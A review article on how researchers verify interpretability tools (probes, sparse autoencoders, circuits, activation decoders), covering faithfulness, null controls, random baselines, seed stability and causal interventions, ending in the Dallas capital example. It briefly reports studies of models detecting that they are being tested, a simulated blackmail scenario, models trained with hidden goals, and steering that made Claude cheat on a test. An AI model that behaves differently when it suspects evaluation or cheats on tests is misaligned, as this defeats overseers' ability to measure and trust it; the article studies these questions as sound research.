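# Verifying the Claims of Interpretability Tools

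## What interpretability tools claim, and what would make a claim true

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a model between its input and its output. It is needed because a training procedure written by engineers sets a language model's billions of numerical weights, and nobody chooses them by hand. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says that people specify how models learn, but not what they learn. Interpretability researchers build tools to find out what models have learned. A tool might report that a certain set of components identifies whom a pronoun refers to, that the model has already selected the rhyme for its next line, or that it has classified its input as a likely safety test. Some of these reports are true, but determining which ones is harder than producing the reports.

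### From text to activations

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then transforms the list at each position. The list at one layer and one token position is called an activation. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the example prompt "New Orleans is in". A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability as the next token and "aardvark" a low one. It computes those probabilities from the last layer's activation at the last token alone, so any information in the prompt that affects the prediction has to reach that activation. Activations are therefore a natural place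 to look for information that a model has computed but not included in its output.

The simplest tool for examining a model's activations is the probe, a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to read one property from them. To train a linear probe, they collect activations from two kinds of prompt, such as test questions and ordinary requests. The probe takes only an activation h as input, not the prompt itself, and researchers fit weights w and an offset b so that the sign of w·h + b shows which kind of prompt h came from.

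A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained without labelled examples, that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Training rewards it for rebuilding the activation accurately and penalises it for using many directions at once. Researchers call each direction a feature. Training doesn't require features to make sense to humans, so a person or a language model labels each one afterwards by looking at the texts on which it is most active and naming what they share, for instance "Texas". The usual test of a label is how well it predicts where the feature will be active. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a label for something merely correlated with the feature can also pass this test.

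While probes and SAEs describe a model's states, a circuit is a subset of its components and connections said to carry out a task. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for finding circuits, and its tasks include the much-studied one of completing a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives an apple to somebody. An attribution graph is a related diagram that shows which features contributed to which on a single prompt. Šekrst and Geld retell a well-known case in which researchers asked Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed a "Texas" feature becoming active on the way to the answer "Austin". Strictly, the graph described a replacement model, a more readable network they had trained to imitate the original. The researchers therefore suppressed "Texas" in the original model and put a California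 feature in its place, and the model answered "Sacramento".

Decoders, the newest family, are language models that take activations as input and answer in prose. Researchers train one kind, the activation oracle, to answer questions about activations. Another kind, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), pairs a verbalizer that describes an activation in text with a reconstructor that rebuilds the activation from that text. In a simulated blackmail scenario from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the NLA's description of Claude's activations included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me," although Claude had written nothing about being in a test.

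### Faithful and plausible

An explanation can be fluent, specific and easy to believe without being true of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that researchers had often conflated. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output.

An explanation can be useful but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights the words a model supposedly relied on. When the model's answer is right, the tool highlights random content words, and when the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users find highlighted content words more convincing, so they trust the model more when it is right and make better decisions, even though every highlight is false. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible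 outcome in a courtroom, where a judge might take an explanation of a reoffending score as the model's real reasoning.

People cannot grade faithfulness by judging the quality of explanations, because if they already understood how the model reasoned, they would not need the explanation. Knowing the correct answers to the task does not help either, because a faithful account of a model's mistake should describe the mistake. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect every explanation to fail somewhere, since it simplifies what it explains, and they ask researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. A more recent thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), adds that researchers can only assess faithfulness through proxy measures, which rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

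The distinction is especially important for decoders, because a language model writes plausible prose whether or not it has evidence for what it says. A confabulation is a fluent, specific statement by a decoder that is unsupported or false. In an example from Anthropic, an NLA attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain it. Anyone with the text can catch that error, but they can't check a statement about what the model was thinking in the same way.

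### Five readings of one report

Before asking whether a report is faithful, one has to settle what it asserts. Take "the model thinks it is being tested". The sentence could mean any of the following:

1. The input text contains signs of a test.
2. The activation carries the information that this is a test.
3. The model uses that information in producing its output.
4. A particular mechanism in the model uses it.
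5. The model believes that it is being tested.

Reading the text is enough to establish that it contains signs of a test. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) lists typical signs, such as mock websites, simplified variable names and questions from famous benchmarks. Spotting them requires no access to the target model (the model under study), which is a problem for decoders. A decoder that recovers the gist of a prompt from an activation can infer "this is a test" on its own, even if the target model never did.

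Showing that the activation carries the information requires a probe that cannot succeed by detecting something else. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to separate benchmark questions from everyday chatbot requests. Devbunova then had another model rewrite everyday requests in the format of benchmark questions, with no mention of a test. The probe classed 94.5% of them as evaluation because it had learned to recognise the benchmark format. When Devbunova retrained it on examples in which format no longer predicted the label, that error fell to 7.2%. The retrained probe may still have learned to recognise a particular dataset, since all its conversational test items came from the same one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter method, building its probe from pairs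 of prompts that match in task, style, length and topic and differ only in wording that suggests a test or real use.

A model may not use information it contains, so to find out whether it does, researchers have to change the information and watch the output. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, did this in tiny two-layer models that learn to close brackets in strings such as ([{}]). They could read from the models how deeply nested the current position was and which bracket had to close next. On the harder versions of the task, erasing the directions that carried depth did not reduce accuracy, although a probe's readings correlated with the true depth at 0.67. Blocking the one attention link to the bracket that had to close next cut accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points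 for a random link. However, further interventions indicated that depth information does help the model form that link, so an erasure that has no effect is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the erased information.

The same gap appears outside toy settings. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), the parent category of a concept was often readable from the activations of Qwen3 14B, a full-size language model, but the directions that carried it only weakly controlled the model's word predictions. Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes an image model that counts objects, in which some middle-layer activations influenced the count although probes could barely read the count from them. A failed probe therefore does not show that a model lacks or ignores a piece of information. There is some evidence that a model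 uses the testing signal itself. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), pushing activations along the signal's direction changed a model's results on three tasks, while random pushes had no effect.

Identifying the mechanism is harder still, because the evidence has to rule out other explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, a function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to enumerate every candidate explanation. Many different subnetworks reproduced the behavior perfectly, and each had several consistent interpretations of which logic gates its neurons implemented. They also took two different algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network where each might be implemented. Both algorithms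 passed the intervention test with perfect scores, each in several places. A researcher who had found only one of these explanations would have had flawless evidence for it, and in a large model nobody can list the alternatives.

A claim that a model believes something has to meet a different kind of standard. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements, each a matter of degree, for calling an internal state belief-like. The state should be accurate on questions where we expect the model to know the answer, and coherent, so that "this is a test" and "this is not a test" get opposite values. It should also be uniform across subjects, and the model should use it as a belief, together with other information, to decide what to output. Some earlier tools fell short of this standard. Herrmann and Levinstein recall probes that appeared to read whether a model took a statement to be true and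 scored over 80% on common facts, but whose accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% once the dataset included negated sentences. Some philosophers add that a state which represents something must be able to get it wrong, as when a model takes a real user for an examiner, though *Representation in large language models* (2025) disputes that this belongs among the criteria.

To check the NLA's reports that a model suspected it was being tested, Anthropic's researchers varied how realistic the prompts were and steered the model towards and away from awareness of testing. The reports changed as expected. Šekrst and Geld object that a state encoding how artificial a prompt looks would have changed in the same way. Their objection seems right. The checks support the existence of a state that tracks the difference between tests and real use, but they don't show that the model believes it is being tested.

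### Association, intervention and counterfactual

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) explains in general terms why these steps fail. It applies a three-level scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to refusal, in which a model declines a harmful request.

At the level of association, the claim is that a layer's activation h predicts refusal, meaning that p(refusal | h) differs from p(refusal). If this is true, refusal is decodable from that layer. This does not show that the layer computes refusal, because something earlier in the network could cause both the activation and the refusal.

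At the level of intervention, researchers replace the activation h with another value h′, let the rest of the computation run, and compare p(refusal | do(h := h′)) with the refusal rate without the change. The "do" means that the researchers set the value of h rather than just observing it. A difference shows that changing this activation affects how often the model refuses the prompts tested. It does not show that the researchers have found the only mechanism, or that the result will hold for new kinds of prompt.

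A counterfactual claim concerns a single case, such as whether a model that complied with a particular harmful request would have refused it if h had been different. One can rerun the same prompt with an edited activation, but Joshi and colleagues consider such claims largely unverifiable at present because they depend on a model of the system that specifies what stays fixed while h changes.

Evidence at one level does not support a claim at a higher level. A probe's accuracy is associational evidence, as is the usual test of an SAE label, while experiments that disable a circuit provide interventional evidence. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half were worded in a way that allowed a stronger reading than the method supported. The count depends on how one interprets verbs like "encodes", and they attribute the problem more to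 the field's unsettled vocabulary than to its findings.

### Why there is no answer key

Researchers cannot check an interpretability tool's claim by looking up the right answer. They have what Herrmann and Levinstein call "perfect low-level access": they can read every weight and activation, change any of them, and rerun the model from the same starting point, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. But they have no record of what the numbers mean, because training adjusts weights to improve predictions without recording what each adjustment was for.

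A tool can do well on its training objective without its coordinates having the meanings claimed for them. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an autoencoder with one coordinate that stands for speech and another for music. If the encoder mixes the two coordinates and the decoder undoes the mixing, the network rebuilds its input exactly as well as before, but neither coordinate means what it did. Training an SAE to use few active directions rules out many such mixtures, but different dictionaries can still score about equally well.

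Expert explanations cannot serve as the answer key either. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) compared automated explanations with published expert ones on six circuit-analysis tasks and concluded that the expert explanations can be subjective or incomplete. Mueller and colleagues note that if they knew a model's true circuit, they could count the connections a method gets right and wrong. For ordinary models they don't know it, so they have to measure how much of the model's performance a proposed circuit recovers.

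The answer is missing most completely where people most want it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) observes that interpretability tools are most needed on questions that no other method can settle, and gives unspoken suspicion of being tested as an example. Its remedy is to test tools on questions of the same shape that do have a checkable answer. Success there counts for only as much as the easy questions resemble the hard ones, and the same limit applies to most of the checks that researchers use:

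- running a tool where there is nothing to find, to see whether it reports a finding anyway;
- changing the state that a report describes, and seeing whether the model's output changes as the report implies;
- building small networks whose workings the researchers know in advance;
- training a language model to have a secret or a hidden goal, and seeing whether a tool finds it;
- comparing a decoder's answer with what a reader of the input text could have said;
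- rebuilding the activation from its description;
- comparing methods that would fail for different reasons;
- using an explanation to predict what the model will do next.

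## Controls: does the tool report a finding when there is nothing to find?

The easiest of these checks is the null control, in which researchers run a tool on something such as a network with random weights or data with shuffled labels. If the tool reports a finding there, the same report about a trained model is weak evidence. The practice became common in work on image classifiers, before language models became the main object of study.

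### Saliency maps

A saliency map is meant to mark the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier's answer. People often judged these maps by eye, so a map looked right if it outlined the bird when the classifier answered "bird". In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tried two tests that don't depend on how the map looks. They replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and redrew the map at each stage. They also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a fresh network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. If a map shows what a network has learned, it should change in both tests.

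Maps of the gradient, which show how much a small change in each pixel would change the output, changed when the model's layers were randomised. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values while tracing the output back to the pixels, gave the same maps however many layers were random. A plain edge detector, which uses neither a model nor training data, produced strikingly similar pictures. Looking at the maps was misleading even for methods that did better. With integrated gradients, which sums gradients over scaled versions of the image, the bird in the image was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, even though randomising just the top layers had already scrambled the signs of the values and reduced the rank correlation with the original map to zero.

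*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the outcome depends on the images. Its experiments used pictures containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, with one network trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. On these pictures, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for each network, and its maps looked different from the ones it produced for a random network. A likely reason the images matter is that when a picture contains a single object, a good map should show the object's outline, which an edge detector also finds. A tool that fails a null control on one kind of data may therefore pass it on another.

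### Control tasks for probes

A probe is itself a trained model, so it may score well because of what it has learned rather than because of what the activations carry. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to tell the difference. They trained probes on activations from ELMo, an early language model, to assign each word one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task they drew a random tag for every distinct word and kept it fixed, so that "cat" might always count as a preposition. No grammatical pattern predicts these tags. A probe can only get them right by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang then defined

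selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The larger probe learned the random tags nearly as well as the real ones, so its 97.3%, though slightly higher than the linear probe's score, is weak evidence about ELMo. When Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer to 10 units, accuracy on real parts of speech fell only to 97.2%, while accuracy on the random tags fell to 80.6%.

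Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 points versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that each word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe to memorise.

Selectivity attributes success on the control task to the probe, but part of that success is due to activations that clearly record which word they came from. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports this problem with a probe that works by prompting a language model. The probe scored 74.48% on random tags, 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite.

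High selectivity does not show that a probe has found the property its designers had in mind, because a control task with random labels only guards against memorisation. Barez and colleagues nevertheless describe high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the target property. Devbunova's first probe for awareness of testing had learned to recognise the format of benchmark questions. It could easily have passed such a control, because the format is present in the activations.

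A control has to test for the shortcut that researchers suspect. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Transplants from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only an activation's position. One of the paper's controls shuffles the real outcomes among activations from the same position, which preserves the link between position and success but destroys every other pattern. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases. The average margin was 0.284 AUROC on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.263 on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

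### Scoring a label

For neurons and SAE features, the finding to test is an English phrase. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to score such phrases. GPT-4 reads passages in which each token is marked with the neuron's activation, and writes a short label for the neuron. A model given the label but not the activations then estimates the neuron's activation on each token of a text. The score is the agreement between the estimated and real activations. OpenAI released GPT-4's labels for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 and reported that humans still wrote better ones.

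A label can be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" covers every case in which the feature is active, but also many in which it isn't. The label "stop after don't" is right whenever it applies but misses the cases with "won't". Bills and colleagues' correlation score tends to favour labels that are too broad. Newer, less expensive methods use a classification task instead. In "detection", a model reads the label and tries to pick out the texts on which the feature is active. In "fuzzing", it sees texts with certain tokens marked and judges whether those tokens activate the feature.

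A label can also hold on one collection of texts and fail on another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model from Google. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences were about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they described historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase. A researcher with only one of these datasets would have found the matching label convincing. Across four datasets, the neurons they examined showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

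Bolukbasi and colleagues also included null controls. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether these were top sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, but also in 82% of the sets for random directions in BERT's activation space, and in only 14% of the sets of random sentences. So the patterns were real properties of the sentences, but they gave no reason to think that neurons were special. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect to the way BERT places similar sentences close together and each dataset in its own region, so that the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be close together and similar. They also found some directions along which a particular word became steadily more frequent, so not every pattern is an illusion.

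Neuron labels do worse under stricter tests, even when judged only by what they claim. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL in two ways. The first test treated each label as a claim that the neuron is active on all texts that refer to the concept and on no others. The second treated it as a claim that the neuron carries the concept forward to the model's output, and checked this by intervening on the neuron. Even the labels with the highest confidence had high error rates on the first test, and their neurons showed little or no causal effect on the second.

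### SAEs on networks that have learned nothing

Researchers hoped SAEs would find better units than neurons, and have judged them largely by label scores and by how well they rebuild activations. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested how a network that has learned nothing scores on these measures. They trained SAEs on open Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised copies of the same models. For some copies, they drew every weight at random, matching the average and spread of the trained weights. For others, they kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for input tokens, or used Pythia's saved state from before training.

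For each SAE, Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features, had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model label them, and scored the labels by fuzzing. On the largest Pythia model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped. Reconstruction was also similar in many settings. When they gave each token new random numbers every time it occurred, so that no word had a stable representation, the labels scored near chance, which shows that the scoring method did not give everything a high score.

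Many of the labels for random networks are probably true, because a random network scrambles the same word in much the same way each time. Suppose an embedding x is a sum of a few directions from a large set, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying x by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which is again a sum of a few directions with the same coefficients. An SAE can find those directions, and a label such as "the word *percent*" will predict when one of them is active. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy models that random networks make their inputs sparser, but did not settle which effect matters more. Either way, a high score is no evidence that the SAE has found something the model learned.

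Heap and colleagues found that a different measure, how widely each feature's activity spread over different tokens, did separate trained models from random ones. In trained models the spread grew with depth, as one would expect if later layers hold more abstract features, while in random models features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models. Earlier experiments also point to limits on the result. Label scores differed between trained and random transformers with only one layer, and the gap was wider in the small Pythia models than in the large ones. On models trained on chess games, SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

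### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and randomised the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which computes how active each feature is, and a dictionary, which holds the direction that each feature adds to the reconstruction. They trained three handicapped versions:

- with a frozen dictionary, the directions keep their random starting values and only the encoder learns;
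- with a soft-frozen dictionary, each direction may move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting value must stay at 0.8 or above (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular);
- with a frozen encoder, random weights determine which inputs excite each feature, and only the thresholds and the dictionary learn.

They compared these with ordinary SAEs on Google's Gemma-2-2B and on Llama-3-8B. The headline results were close on all four standard measures.

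| Measure | What it tests | Fully trained SAE | SAE with random parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Fraction of the activations' variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | Accuracy of a model that uses a label to predict which texts activate the feature | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | Accuracy of the best single feature at classifying a concept such as sentiment (guessing scores 0.50) | 0.72 | 0.69 |
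| Causal editing | Success at changing one fact while leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The causal-editing result is the most surprising because causal tests are supposed to be harder to pass by accident. In this test, researchers encode the token "Paris" with the SAE, train a mask that selects which feature values to overwrite with those of "Tokyo", and put the rebuilt activation back into the model. If the edit works, the model places Paris in Japan but still answers that people there speak French. The score averages the success rates for changing the target fact and for preserving the others.

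The closest matches come mostly from the soft-frozen version, which is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value consists of 0.8 times that value plus 0.6 times a perpendicular direction that can be learned freely. That learned component of 0.6 is substantial, because two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

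Reconstruction fell to 0.58 with the dictionary fully frozen and to 0.60 with the encoder fully frozen. Causal editing scores fell to between 0.57 and 0.62 with a frozen dictionary and to 0.63 with a frozen encoder. The editing score averages two success rates, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5.

It also matters which part of the SAE is random. Label scores and sparse probing both depend on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. An SAE with a frozen dictionary can therefore still learn features that score well on both measures, so the proper baseline for them is a frozen encoder. In one comparison of sparse probing, the frozen encoder scored 0.65 and the trained SAE scored 0.70. Random features thus achieved three-quarters of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing, which is a damaging result for sparse probing. Korznikov and colleagues explain that among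 tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. Label scores separated the two SAEs more clearly. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's features scored above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90.

So the standard measures respond to learning, but only weakly to whether the dictionary's directions are the right ones. A simulation in the same paper supports this reading. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, most of them rare. Three of the four kinds of SAE they trained explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features. They criticize the measures, not SAEs in general, and propose that anyone designing a new SAE show that it clearly outperforms the frozen versions.

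### Do two runs find the same features?

If quite different dictionaries can score about equally well, an SAE's features may depend on accidents of training. The simplest test is to train the same SAE twice on the same data, changing only the random seed that sets its initial weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this for several language models. Because features come in no particular order, the researchers used the Hungarian algorithm to match the two SAEs' features one to one, making the average similarity as high as possible. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by dictionary direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

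SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B from different random seeds, shared only 30% of their features. SAEs with about 32,000 features on Pythia 160M shared 42%. The share of unmatched features fell slowly as more runs were added, and with nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features still appeared in none of the others. The overlap was smaller for SAEs with more features and increased with longer training.

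The unshared features had lower label scores on average, but some scored very well, so they were not all noise. One, with a score of 0.865, was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest partner in the other SAE was unrelated. A feature can therefore have an accurate label and still be missing from the next run, so null controls and repeatability checks catch different problems. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features the model truly uses.

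Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic, and offer a measure of consistency called the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC. It uses the same kind of pairing but averages the similarities instead of counting those above a threshold. For two dictionaries with n directions each,

PW-MCC = (1/n) · max Σ |cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)|,

where the sum runs over the n pairs and the maximum is over all ways of pairing each direction aᵢ with a different bⱼ. If three pairs have cosines of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.20, the PW-MCC is 0.71. Two identical dictionaries score 1 even if their features are in a different order.

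On Pythia 160M, Song and colleagues reached a PW-MCC of about 0.80 with TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the most active features and set the rest to zero. Features that were active more often were more consistent, with average similarity rising from 0.51 for the rarest group to 0.96 for the most common. Paired features with more similar directions also tended to have more similar meanings. When a language model rated the similarity of their labels from 1 to 10, the pairs with the most similar directions averaged 8.28 and those with the least similar averaged 1.71.

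The 0.80 is compatible with the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found on the same model. The 0.80 is an average, while the 42% is a count under a strict definition. Song and colleagues also used a dictionary half the size and chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency. The two papers do disagree about TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found them less stable than the older ReLU type, in which a penalty keeps most features inactive, while Song and colleagues found them more stable. The comparisons used different language models and tuning, either of which could explain the conflict.

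Consistency between runs is also an imperfect guide to whether an SAE has found the true features. Song and colleagues ran a simulation in which they gave an SAE twice as many features as the data contained. Each run matched the true features closely, at 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77, because the extra features let different runs find different good approximations of the same true features. Two runs can also agree and both be wrong if they share a bias. Because the pairing picks the best matches out of thousands, even unrelated dictionaries score above zero. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to networks that solve equations from physics, therefore reports the score of two random dictionaries of the same size alongside its own.

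*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of seeds so far, explains much of the instability. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated, for each feature, the probability that a similar one appears in another run. The average was about 0.75, but few features were near it. Many recurred in almost every run, and a smaller group recurred in almost none. The unstable features were active less often, and their labels tended to mention fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them did little harm. Removing stable features harmed reconstruction and the model's predictions far more, even when the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one to allow for the unstable features' lower activity.

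Yet the unstable features from different runs occupied largely the same region of activation space. The SAEs had found the same low-dimensional structure but described it with different directions. If a deception feature found in one SAE is missing from the next run, the model may still carry the information, but there is little reason to treat that particular direction as one of the model's own units.

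### Explanations as hypotheses

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis at the time found locations in the salmon's brain whose signal predicted the emotional content, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. The paper reproduces the effect with a BERT model whose weights are random. In the model's activations on 300 film reviews, some components correlated "significantly" with whether the review was positive, and a probe achieved better than trivial accuracy.

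A correction for multiple tests would remove those correlations. In harder cases the effect is large compared with chance but not compared with what a random network produces, so the paper proposes random networks as the standard of comparison. Suppose a probe reads sentiment from a trained model with 85% accuracy. Researchers run the same analysis on B randomised copies of the model and count how many, k, do at least as well. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this good if training made no difference, is (k + 1)/(B + 1). With 20 copies and none reaching 85%, it is 1/21, or just under 0.05. For a probe or an SAE, this takes little compute because the language model doesn't need to be retrained.

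Each null tests a different alternative explanation. A random network shows whether a finding depends on training at all, and a partly trained one shows whether it depends on the later stages of training. Randomly rotating the activations tests whether individual neurons are special. Bolukbasi and colleagues did something similar with random directions. For a decoder, the natural comparison is a model that reads only the input text. Researchers can also protect a null test from their own choices by fixing those choices in advance. PhysSAE fixed its predictions, thresholds and scoring rules in code, and stored a timestamped fingerprint of that code, before training its test networks.

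More broadly, the paper proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions about the network the explanation should answer (such as what the output would be if a certain activation had another value), which kinds of explanation they allow, and how they measure error. The best explanation is the one with the smallest average error over those questions, and researchers should report how uncertain it is. The paper argues that most fixes so far, including random baselines, are statistical remedies that the field adopted one at a time. This is its reply to the objection that the failures are specific to particular methods and that better methods will fix them. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses rather than test them.

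Null controls cannot show which explanation is right when several incompatible ones have equally small errors, as happened with the tiny XOR network of Méloux and colleagues, and neither can more precise measurement. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two causes of this problem. When many explanations fit because the evidence is only correlational, as with probes and SAEs, it recommends allowing fewer kinds of explanation. When the network itself has several mechanisms that could each produce the behavior on their own, it recommends more targeted interventions.

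## Causal interventions and what they can prove

A random baseline shows whether a finding depends on what a model has learned, but researchers have to intervene to learn whether the model uses what a tool has found. How much they can conclude depends on what they change and what they replace it with.

### Ablation, patching and steering

An ablation removes a component's contribution by overwriting its activation. Researchers can set the activation to zero, to its average over a set of texts (mean ablation), or to the value it had on another text picked at random (resample ablation). If the model then fails at a task, either its performance depended on the component or the replacement value disrupted the rest of the computation.

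Activation patching replaces a component's activation with one from a run on another text, which researchers choose. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates the method with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Researchers run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and store one component's activation, then run it on the Colosseum prompt and replace that component's activation with the stored one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

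Most patches only shift the answer part of the way, so researchers put the effect on a scale. Let D be the model's raw score (its logit) for "Paris" minus its raw score for "Rome". Then

normalized effect = (D after the patch − D on the Colosseum prompt) / (D on the Eiffel Tower prompt − D on the Colosseum prompt).

Suppose D is 4 on the Eiffel Tower prompt, −4 on the Colosseum prompt, and 2 on the Colosseum prompt after the patch. The effect is (2 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.75, so the patch restored three-quarters of the preference for "Paris". An effect of 0 would mean that the patch left D unchanged.

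Researchers can also patch a single direction and leave the rest of the activation alone. If v is a vector of length 1, and a_A and a_B are the component's activations on prompts A and B, patching from A into B along v gives

a_B + (v·a_A − v·a_B) v.

If the activation measures 3 along v on prompt A and −1 on prompt B, the patch adds 4v.

Steering does not use a second prompt. Researchers add αv to the activation, where v is a direction they believe carries some concept and α is a strength they choose. With an NLA, they can derive v from an edited description. Luo Lab's *how emotions affect llms* describes an experiment in which researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a test and increased the activations that corresponded to desperation. The model began to cheat. This shows that those activations can make the model cheat, but not that they are the reason it cheats when nobody is steering it, since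 the researchers chose how much to increase them. Patching from a real prompt stays closer to normal operation because, as Mueller and colleagues point out, it only gives components values that they would take on some actual input.

### The Dallas test

An experiment in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) is a good example of an intervention that could have refuted the explanation it tested. The researchers wanted to know how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might first identify the state as Texas and then retrieve its capital, or it might have memorised the ending from a similar sentence in training.

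The replacement model used a transcoder, a network whose 30 million features stand in for the original model's neurons. The researchers grouped related features by hand and drew the attribution graph. In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote the answer "Austin". The graph also contained a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypassed the "Texas" features.

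The researchers then returned to the original model and suppressed one group of features at a time by setting them to a negative multiple of their usual values. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected the features for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened the features for saying a capital but left "Texas" largely unchanged. Suppressing the features for saying a capital made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

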